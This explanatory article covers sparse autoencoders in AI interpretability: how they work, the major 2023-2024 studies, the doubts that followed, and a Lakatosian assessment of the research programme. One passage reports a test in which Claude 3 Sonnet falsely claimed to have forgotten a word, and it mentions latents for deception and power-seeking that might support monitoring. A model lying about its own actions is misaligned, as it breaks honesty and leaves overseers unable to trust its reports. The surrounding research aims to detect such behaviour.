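# Sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability: what was promised, what was found, and whether the research programme is still progressing

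## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what problem was it built to solve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a concept a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal mechanisms. In 2023 and 2024 they became the field's leading method for splitting a model into parts. Researchers now disagree about how much SAEs reveal and whether research on them is still advancing.

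Interpretability exists as a field because language models learn their abilities from data. Developers design the training process rather than the abilities themselves, so they can release a capable system without understanding how it works, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). To take such a system apart, researchers have to decide what to treat as its parts.

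### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs using learned weights. A layer of 512 neurons gives every token a vector of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space.

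Many of a model's neurons, which seem the natural parts to study, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at the AI company Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An observer who sees that neuron fire learns very little about what the model has picked up from the text.

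### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a concept that the model represents, and its direction is a fixed pattern across the neurons. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Using them causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

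*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning rarely present, even though the stored features then interfere with one another. The networks were trained to compress a list of artificial feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Their output passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage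 and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters with a calculation for two features and one neuron. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is present independently with probability p. The neuron holds the value of feature 1 minus the value of feature 2. A positive value is read as feature 1, a negative value as feature 2, and zero as neither. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The squared error is then 1 on each feature, so the expected total is 2p². A neuron that stores only feature 1, with feature 2 always read as absent, has an expected error of p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01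 without, which is fifty times larger.

The general version of this result is called compressed sensing. A long list of numbers usually cannot be recovered from a shorter summary, but it often can if most of the numbers are zero. So if a model's features are sparse, a method that exploits the sparsity may be able to separate them.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, which therefore don't overlap, will both affect both neurons if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build models whose neurons each responded to a single feature. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this using an example with one on-off neuron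 and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. They gave up on redesigning the model and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

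Undoing superposition requires finding more directions than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis and related methods cannot do this, because they return at most one direction per dimension. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, which can outnumber the dimensions. Any given activation vector is then the sum of a few directions from the dictionary.

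An SAE is an approximate form of dictionary learning that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it after trying several classic algorithms, partly because it can handle billions of training examples. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE resembles the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as they are at separating features. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later work repeating it left open whether it holds empirically.

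The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers. W_e is a table of learned weights with m rows and n columns, where m is normally much larger than n. b_d is a learned list of n numbers that shifts the data towards a common centre, and b_e is a learned list of m numbers that raises or lowers the threshold at which each row responds. f(x) is a list of m numbers, none of them negative. Each entry is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its number is above zero.

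The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the list:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

W_d is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Column i is the direction for latent i and has length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent, sums the results and adds b_d back. The output x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

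L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_m(x))

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The bracket adds up the strengths of all m latents, and λ is a positive number, chosen by the researcher, that sets how heavily this sum is penalised. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that a high λ gives short lists of active latents but poor reconstructions, while a low λ gives accurate reconstructions from long lists that are harder to interpret. In the 2023 Anthropic study, n was 512, m ranged from 512 to 131,072 across training runs, and the SAEs were trained on about 8 billion activation vectors.

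The loss has no term for concepts or meaning. People label latents afterwards, typically by reading the passages on which they fire most strongly. A latent is therefore at best an estimate of a feature, and many researchers keep the two words separate for that reason, although Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for both. "Feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three, and their working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for.

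### A worked example

Suppose two neurons, which can take negative values, represent three features. The features' directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two decimals. Every feature changes the first neuron's activation, so that neuron is polysemantic. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is 2d_2, or about (−1, 1.73).

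An SAE that has learned the right three directions must still find the strengths, and reconstruction alone does not settle them. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to every strength leaves the total unchanged:

t·d_1 + (2 + t)·d_2 + t·d_3 = 2d_2 + t(d_1 + d_2 + d_3) = 2d_2

Every code of the form (t, 2 + t, t), with t zero or more, rebuilds the activation perfectly, so (1, 3, 1) is as accurate as (0, 2, 0). The penalty favours the code whose strengths have the smallest sum. That sum is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so the answer is (0, 2, 0), where only feature 2 is active.

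The encoder can reach this answer in one step. Suppose the rows of W_e are the three directions and b_d and b_e are zero. Multiplying W_e by the activation gives (−1, 2, −1), and the ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros. Shi and colleagues, who use the same geometry, warn that if all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were. No decoder of any kind can distinguish those cases, so the method depends on such coincidences being rare.

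The penalty also increases with how strongly a feature fires, so the SAE can lower its loss by outputting slightly less than the true value. If the true strength is 2 and the SAE outputs s, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE outputs 1.9. Researchers call this side effect shrinkage, and several later designs were intended to remove it.

### L0 and explained variance

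Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does its stated job. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower value means a sparser description. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean of all the activation vectors. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means that the SAE does no better than giving the mean every time. In the example above, suppose that the three features take turns, one per token, equally often and always at strength 2. The mean is then zero and the lower average is 4. Shrinkage to 1.9 produces an error of 0.01 on each token, so explained variance is 0.9975 and L0 is 1.

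Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at L0 values from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 160, about 160 latents, or 0.2% of the total, are active on a typical token. L0 and reconstruction quality are only informative together, since an SAE can usually reconstruct better by letting more latents fire. Neither measures whether a latent matches anything the model represents.

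### Linear probes and steering

Much of the argument about SAEs concerns how they compare with linear probes and how well they work for steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept chosen in advance, such as whether a passage is in French. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that concept, although the model may never use it.

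Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Bricken and colleagues steered a model by holding a latent for Arabic script at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers.

Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labels or a specific concept to look for. It could therefore in principle find concepts nobody thought to test for, which is a large part of its appeal.

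### How opinion divided, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues publish their decomposition of a one-layer language model, report latents that are much easier to interpret than neurons, and name scaling up to frontier models as one of the most important next steps.
- 2024: The method reaches large models. OpenAI researchers train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, Anthropic trains one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet (about 12 million of which ever fire), and Google DeepMind releases more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models under the name Gemma Scope.
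- January 2025: Sharkey and colleagues describe sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of unsupervised decomposition methods in the field, and list its substantial limitations. Among them is the GPT-4 result: with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.
- March 2025: Google DeepMind's interpretability team cuts back its SAE research after disappointing results on downstream tasks, meaning tasks that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability.
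- June 2025: Shu and colleagues, in the revised version of their survey, still call SAEs a "particularly promising direction".
- February 2026: Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability.
- September 2026: Shi and colleagues catalogue ways in which SAEs misrepresent features, and also find that features recovered by SAEs and related methods support useful detection and intervention in particular settings.

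## What did the 2023 and 2024 studies find, and what did their authors expect next?

Most of the early evidence for SAEs comes from four studies published between September 2023 and June 2024. Two research groups started with small models to test whether people could interpret the latents. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI then tried the method on commercial models.

### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied about the simplest language model they could not already explain, a one-layer model trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They trained SAEs on its 512 neurons and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. They set aside 460 latents that fired extremely rarely or never.

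One of Bricken and colleagues' main examples is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times its base rate. The share is only 25% where the latent is barely active and reaches 98% where it is strongly active. To check whether the latent misses Arabic text, they scored tokens by how much more likely they would be in Arabic script than in ordinary text. The latent's activity correlated with that score at 0.74. Some misses occur because other latents also respond to Arabic script. On the Arabic prefix "al-", for example, this latent can be inactive while a different Arabic latent fires. No single neuron matches the latent, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

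A latent could match a pattern in the text without the model using it. To test this, the team subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vector and let the model continue, and its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. SAE training uses no information about what the model does after the layer the SAE is trained on, so this result is separate evidence that the model uses the latent's direction. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and trained an SAE on it. That SAE also had an Arabic latent, and its activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91. The median latent in the main dictionary correlated at 0.72 with its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

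Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked such examples because a computer can easily recognise a script. To judge more typical latents, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He proposed a meaning for each and gave it a total score out of 14, based on his confidence in it, its fit with the evidence and its specificity. A polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning when only its strongest activations are shown, so he scored weak and strong activations separately, across 412 ranges in all. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but Jermyn was the only rater and had helped to write the scoring rules.

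For a larger sample, the team used auto-interpretation, in which a language model describes a latent and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the latent fires. Latents again scored higher than neurons. In a related test, Claude used the descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

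None of this shows how much of the layer the latents account for. Bricken and colleagues estimated that by feeding the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model and measuring its prediction loss:

share recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_removed is the loss with the layer's output set to zero. If removing the layer raised the loss from 3 to 4 and the reconstruction raised it to 3.21, the share would be 79%. The main dictionary's share was also 79%, and a dictionary with 131,072 latents reached 94.5%. The team urged caution about these figures, because the last few percent may depend on a very large number of rare features and because some polysemanticity may go unnoticed in weak activations. They also had no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was good,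 and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark".

### A parallel study and a replication

A separate group had reached similar conclusions shortly before. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported that SAE latents score higher on auto-interpretation than the output of comparable methods, and that training an SAE takes orders of magnitude less computing power than training the model under study. In interim reports before the paper, Cunningham had worked on a six-layer model, which made it less likely that the results were specific to one-layer networks. The group's main claims are comparative, so a latent can be easier to interpret than a neuron and still be hard to interpret.

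Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment on the one-layer study, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to replicate. A significant fraction of his latents were interpretable. But more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those had encoders pointing in the same direction. He could not work out what that direction meant, and it reappeared when he retrained from other random starting points.

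### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic published the study online in May 2024, and a copy appeared on arXiv in May 2026. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Larger SAEs wasted more of their capacity. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

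The best-known latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude.

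Other latents track more abstract concepts. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing it on made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. Another latent represents addition, and holding it high made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

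Templeton and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps in an answer. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off latents one at a time to see which ones contributed most to the answer "Sacramento". The five most important represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, using the same procedure, they found only latents close to the input or the output.

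The model could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The more often a concept occurred in text, the more likely it was to have a latent. For each SAE, the chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. The largest SAE had about 12 million such latents, so a concept had to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, an even chance of finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion such latents.

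Anthropic was interested partly in safety, and its team found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and flaws in code. In one test, they told the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers turned that latent up, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This test used a single prompt, and the team warned against reading much into such latents, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

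"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists several limitations. The researchers trained their SAEs on a loss that is only a proxy for interpretability, and they had no ground truth to check it against. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude had. They also expected some features to be spread over several layers, which an SAE trained at one point in the model cannot fully untangle.

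### GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). They replaced the penalty on latent strengths with a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, strengths of 0.4, 3, 1 and 2 would become 0, 3, 0 and 2. This lets researchers set the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable penalty.

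Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved predictably with the size of the SAE and the number of active latents, and their changes to training left few dead latents even in the largest runs. But GPT-4 still predicted text much less well from the reconstructions than from its real activations. They considered good reconstruction insufficient and proposed testing whether an SAE recovers features researchers already expect, whether simple descriptions explain when latents fire, and whether each latent affects only a few of the model's outputs.

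### Seven expectations

These publications contain seven expectations about where the work would lead. Their authors hedged nearly all of them.

1. The next obstacle is engineering. When Anthropic announced the one-layer results in October 2023, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models felt, for the first time, like "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues illustrated the scale of the task with a layer of 10,000 neurons. An SAE with 100 latents per neuron would need two tables of 10,000 by 1,000,000 weights, or 20 billion in total. They added that a full solution to superposition would still leave people with far too many latents to study by hand.

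2. Most latents in large models will be monosemantic. Nobody put it quite so strongly. Bricken and colleagues were "quite hopeful" in 2023 that SAEs or similar methods would work on frontier models, and had the informal impression that almost all their latents were interpretable once they excluded the very rare ones. They did not believe that even those were completely monosemantic.

3. Larger dictionaries will approach full coverage. Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that larger SAEs "may" be able to extract the features they had missed, though they thought that this would require much more efficient algorithms. Gao and colleagues reasoned a month later that SAEs must be very large to recover all the relevant features. Bricken and colleagues had already raised the possibility that there is no correct number of features to find.

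4. Latents will allow monitoring. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed watching for a particular feature among the uses of a good decomposition, and Anthropic hoped that the work would "eventually" let it monitor models from the inside. Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers "might hope" to know reliably whether a model is lying.

5. Latents will allow precise steering. Cunningham and colleagues said in 2023 that SAEs "could" make targeted editing of models easier. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues called steering with latents "remarkably effective". In a few cases, they compared it with directions that they had computed by subtracting activations on one set of examples from activations on another, and most of those directions failed to steer the model as intended. They had made no rigorous comparison, however, and left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

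6. Researchers will build circuits from latents. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. Cunningham and colleagues thought in 2023 that SAEs "could" help to map circuits, and Bricken and colleagues described their decomposition as a foothold for that work. Templeton and colleagues considered it the natural next step in 2024, but were increasingly worried that interference between overlapping features would make the connections hard to read.

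7. SAEs will help to make AI safer. Cunningham and colleagues described an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety: a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee that it will not, for example, deceive people. They hoped in 2023 to have taken a step towards it. Anthropic's announcement that year expressed a more general hope of safer and more reliable models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues stated plainly that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

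### Doubts at the time

Some researchers were already publishing results unfavourable to SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues cite several of them. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 expected features of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. This counts against SAEs because earlier work had found that such a model represents the board as directions in its activations. Evan Anders and co-workers found that SAEs trained on small toy models learned composed features, where one latent stands for a combination, such as a red square, even though the model has separate features for red and for square. Wes Gurnee examined the part of the activations that SAEs fail to rebuild and called the errors pathological.

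Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported mixed results in a 2024 progress update, when scaling up SAEs was one of its two main goals. The team used SAEs to analyse steering directions from earlier research and found them highly interpretable. Rebuilding those directions from SAE latents improved steering in some cases, but in others the team struggled to match the originals. It considered auto-interpretation useful but warned that it might introduce systematic biases.

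## What does the research programme hold fixed, and how can progress be told from patching?

By mid-2024, SAE researchers had striking examples, a list of known faults and several ideas for changing the method to fix them. Such changes are hard to judge one at a time, because researchers in a healthy field also revise their methods when results go wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge changes of this kind in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He wrote mainly about physics, and SAE researchers do not usually use his terms, so applying them to SAEs takes some interpretation.

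### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos starts from the logical point that a theory predicts an observation only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments or the starting conditions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. Scientists can therefore keep the theory and revise an assumption instead.

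Lakatos defines a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions that scientists have decided to keep. He calls the assumptions they are willing to revise the protective belt. Newton's hard core was his laws of motion and gravitation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), an astronomer who finds a planet off its predicted path keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet. A programme also has a positive heuristic, which is a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with one point-like planet and a fixed sun, then let the sun move, added more planets and gave them size. He made these changes for theoretical reasons, before any observation required them.

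Protecting a core is therefore normal, and Lakatos judges a programme by its revisions. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact that the previous version did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true, even if only occasionally. He calls a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise.

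The new facts also have to be more than further examples of an old one. Someone who knows that swan A is white makes no progress, in Lakatos's sense, by finding that swan B is white too. Finding another batch of readable latents in a similar model is much the same. Going from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet was a riskier test, because the method could have failed on a model that large.

### Good and bad repairs in Bohr's theory of the atom

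Niels Bohr and his followers revised their theory of the atom many times between 1913 and 1925. In this theory, an atom gives off light of a particular frequency when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. Later versions predicted some frequencies that nobody observed. Wolfgang Pauli explained why these frequencies were missing with his exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from being in the same state. The principle also reshaped the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts not yet known, so Lakatos counts it as a success.

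Bohr's followers did worse with molecules made of two atoms. The theory implied that certain frequencies in the light from these molecules would be proportional to

(m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1

where m is a whole number that labels the molecule's energy levels. For m = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 1, 3 and 5. Measurements disagreed, so they replaced m² with m(m + 1), which changes the result to

(m + 1)(m + 2) − m(m + 1) = 2m + 2

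or 2, 4 and 6. The new formula fitted, but Lakatos calls the change "sadly ad hoc". Wave mechanics, which replaced Bohr's programme, later explained the revisions of this period properly. An ad hoc revision can therefore be correct. The trouble is that the people who make it have no reason to believe it except that it fits.

Lakatos describes three ways in which a revision can be ad hoc:

- It predicts nothing that the previous version did not.
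- It makes new predictions, but all of them fail.
- It makes new predictions and some come true, but it has no connection with the programme's plan, so the series becomes a patchwork.

Without a rule against patchworks, scientists could make any theory count as progressive by attaching an unrelated claim that happened to be true. Lakatos thought much of the social psychology of his day was patchwork, with statistical techniques producing a stream of minor confirmations. SAE researchers can adjust many settings and report many scores, so their work is open to the same suspicion.

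### What makes a prediction new

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if scientists did not expect it when they proposed the theory. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return. But Bohr's theory implied a formula that Johann Balmer had already found for the light from hydrogen. Lakatos wanted to give Bohr credit for this, so he let a known fact count as new when a theory interprets it in a new way. Martin Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988) describes this as watering down a very strong requirement.

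Elie Zahar proposed an alternative in 1973. In its form now called use-novelty, evidence is new for a theory if the theory's author did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. Zahar's example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), was that Einstein did not use this fact to construct general relativity, so it still counts as new evidence for the theory. *State of the field*, a 2013 review, describes how use-novelty replaced the requirement that the prediction come before the evidence. John Worrall developed the idea further, and his *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014) explicitly denies that the order of theory and evidence affects how strongly the evidence confirms the theory.

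Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's knowledge and intentions seem to have no bearing on how well supported the theory is. Colin Howson gave an example in which evidence supports a hypothesis built from it. Suppose a person draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30% are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black comes from the draws, and the draws support it well.

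Howson's example works because nobody doubts the background assumption that every draw has the same chance of being black. SAE training, by contrast, fits directions to activations on the assumption that the activations are sparse sums of directions. That assumption is part of what is in dispute, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence for it.

Evidence that played no part in training is more useful. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model predicted less Arabic script. This result was hardly surprising, but it is use-novel because SAE training ignores a latent's effects on the output. Researchers can lose this advantage without noticing. If they try twenty penalties and keep the SAE with the most interpretable latents, they have used interpretability to choose the design, so a high score on the same measure is no longer a new fact.

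Another test, suggested by Alan Musgrave in 1974, is whether the best rival theory makes the same prediction. For SAEs, this means asking whether a linear probe or another simple method would have found the same thing.

### A hard core for SAE research

While they changed nearly everything else, SAE researchers mostly kept four assumptions:

- A model represents concepts as directions in its activations.
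- Only a few of these concepts are active at once.
- Researchers can find the directions without labelled examples.
- People can understand the directions they find.

The belt then consists of the penalty, the activation function, the size of the dictionary, the choice of layer, the training data and the procedure for labelling latents. It even includes the choice of an SAE over other kinds of dictionary learning. Gao and colleagues changed the penalty, and Templeton and colleagues changed the layer and the size of the dictionary, without giving up any of the four assumptions. Bricken and colleagues arrived at many of their settings by trial and error. For example, they reset latents that had stopped firing during training to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

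The assumption about directions has also survived an apparent counterexample, as a hard core should. Bricken and colleagues recount that Li and co-workers had found features that a model did not seem to represent as directions. Nanda and co-workers then found a description under which the same features were directions, and Bricken and colleagues regard the matter as resolved. By Lakatos's standard, the new description was an advance only if it also predicted something further.

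The assumption that people can understand the directions fits less well among the programme's fixed assumptions. Bricken and colleagues treat it as a condition for a useful decomposition. People must be able to tell when each latent fires and how it affects later layers, and the two must be consistent. The latents must also explain a significant part of what the layer does. If nobody could make sense of an SAE's latents, researchers could conclude that this decomposition had failed and still believe that the model has understandable features. Human understanding therefore seems to be as much a goal of the programme as a belief about models.

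### True units or a useful approximation

Bricken and colleagues also asked whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took "an agnostic position", although the similarity between dictionaries from two separately trained models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond individual models. The programme could still have had a core despite this caution, because Lakatos thought that hard cores develop slowly. But that core could be the strong claim that models are made of features or the weaker claim that features are a convenient description, and evidence against the strong claim may not count against the weaker one.

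The strong core is the claim that features are the real units with which the model computes. If it is true, larger dictionaries should settle on a stable list of features, SAEs trained separately on the same activations should find the same ones, and the unexplained part of the activations should shrink as the list nears completion. The weak core is the claim that a short list of directions is a good enough approximation for some purpose. Two different dictionaries can then both be useful, but the claim loses support if other methods serve that purpose equally well or better.

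The weak core is easier to defend because it rules out less. If a researcher claims that features are real units and then, after bad results, claims only that they are useful, the change is what Lakatos calls a content-decreasing reinterpretation. It removes the conflict with the evidence by weakening the claim. This criticism does not apply to Bricken and colleagues, who left open from the start whether features are real units. Defenders of the weak core still need to make predictions, so they have to specify what SAEs are useful for. "SAEs are useful" is too vague to test, but researchers can test whether SAE latents detect harmful requests better than a linear probe trained on the same examples.

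### The objection that an SAE is only a tool

SAEs might deserve to be judged like microscopes. A microscope makes no predictions, and correcting a blurred lens doesn't make microscopy a degenerating research programme. But people need a theory to interpret what an instrument shows them, and Lakatos gives an example from chemistry. In 1815, William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Jean Stas later measured chlorine at about 35.5, which seemed to refute him. The measurement relied on the theory that chemical purification leaves a single kind of atom. But ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds that behave alike in chemical reactions, so Stas had carefully measured an average. The chemist Frederick Soddy compared such work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

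Reading a latent relies on a similar theory. If someone takes an active deception latent as a sign that the model is representing deception, they are assuming that the SAE has separated the model's features correctly. If the SAE has merged or split features, the reading can be precise and repeatable but still misleading.

The objection has more force when researchers use SAEs only to get ideas, which they then test by other means. A criterion from the philosopher Larry Laudan suits that use better. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he measured progress by adding up the empirical problems a theory solves, weighted by importance, and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates. He did not require novel predictions, so a theory gets credit for explaining already known facts.

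The two criteria can conflict. A design that removes shrinkage but leads to no new predictions is ad hoc by Lakatos's definition, but an improvement on earlier SAEs by Laudan's. The improvement is modest, because the sparsity penalty caused the shrinkage and researchers who use other methods never had the problem. Laudan's criterion is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding how to count problems and how much each one matters.

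### Sharkey's two waves and a crisis

In his June 2025 blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey, lead author of the 2025 review of open problems, draws on another philosopher, Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, until unsolved anomalies build up and cause a crisis, after which a new paradigm takes over. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought using networks of simple units. He identifies two smaller paradigms within it, which he calls waves.

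During the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks contain interpretable structure at all, but they could not deal with polysemantic neurons. The second wave began in 2022 with the work of Elhage and colleagues on superposition, and its researchers adopted SAEs and related methods. Sharkey felt that this wave had recently entered a crisis, especially since Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results in March 2025. He lists these anomalies:

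- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Researchers have no general way to identify features that occupy several dimensions, or to tell where one ends and another begins.
- The paradigm does not explain why features have the geometrical arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, but the latents in larger ones are not basic units.
- Larger dictionaries divide one latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its work.
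- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or components.
- Results on downstream tasks are mixed.

Most of these are problems for the strong core, which requires features to be definite units. The weak core can hold even if the definition of a feature is unclear or the list of features is unstable. Poor results on downstream tasks threaten it much more, as does absorption when someone relies on a latent to catch every case of a concept.

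Sharkey calls his own post vague and handwavy, and he thinks researchers can still make real progress within the second wave. He also has a stake in what replaces it, because his team works on parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations.

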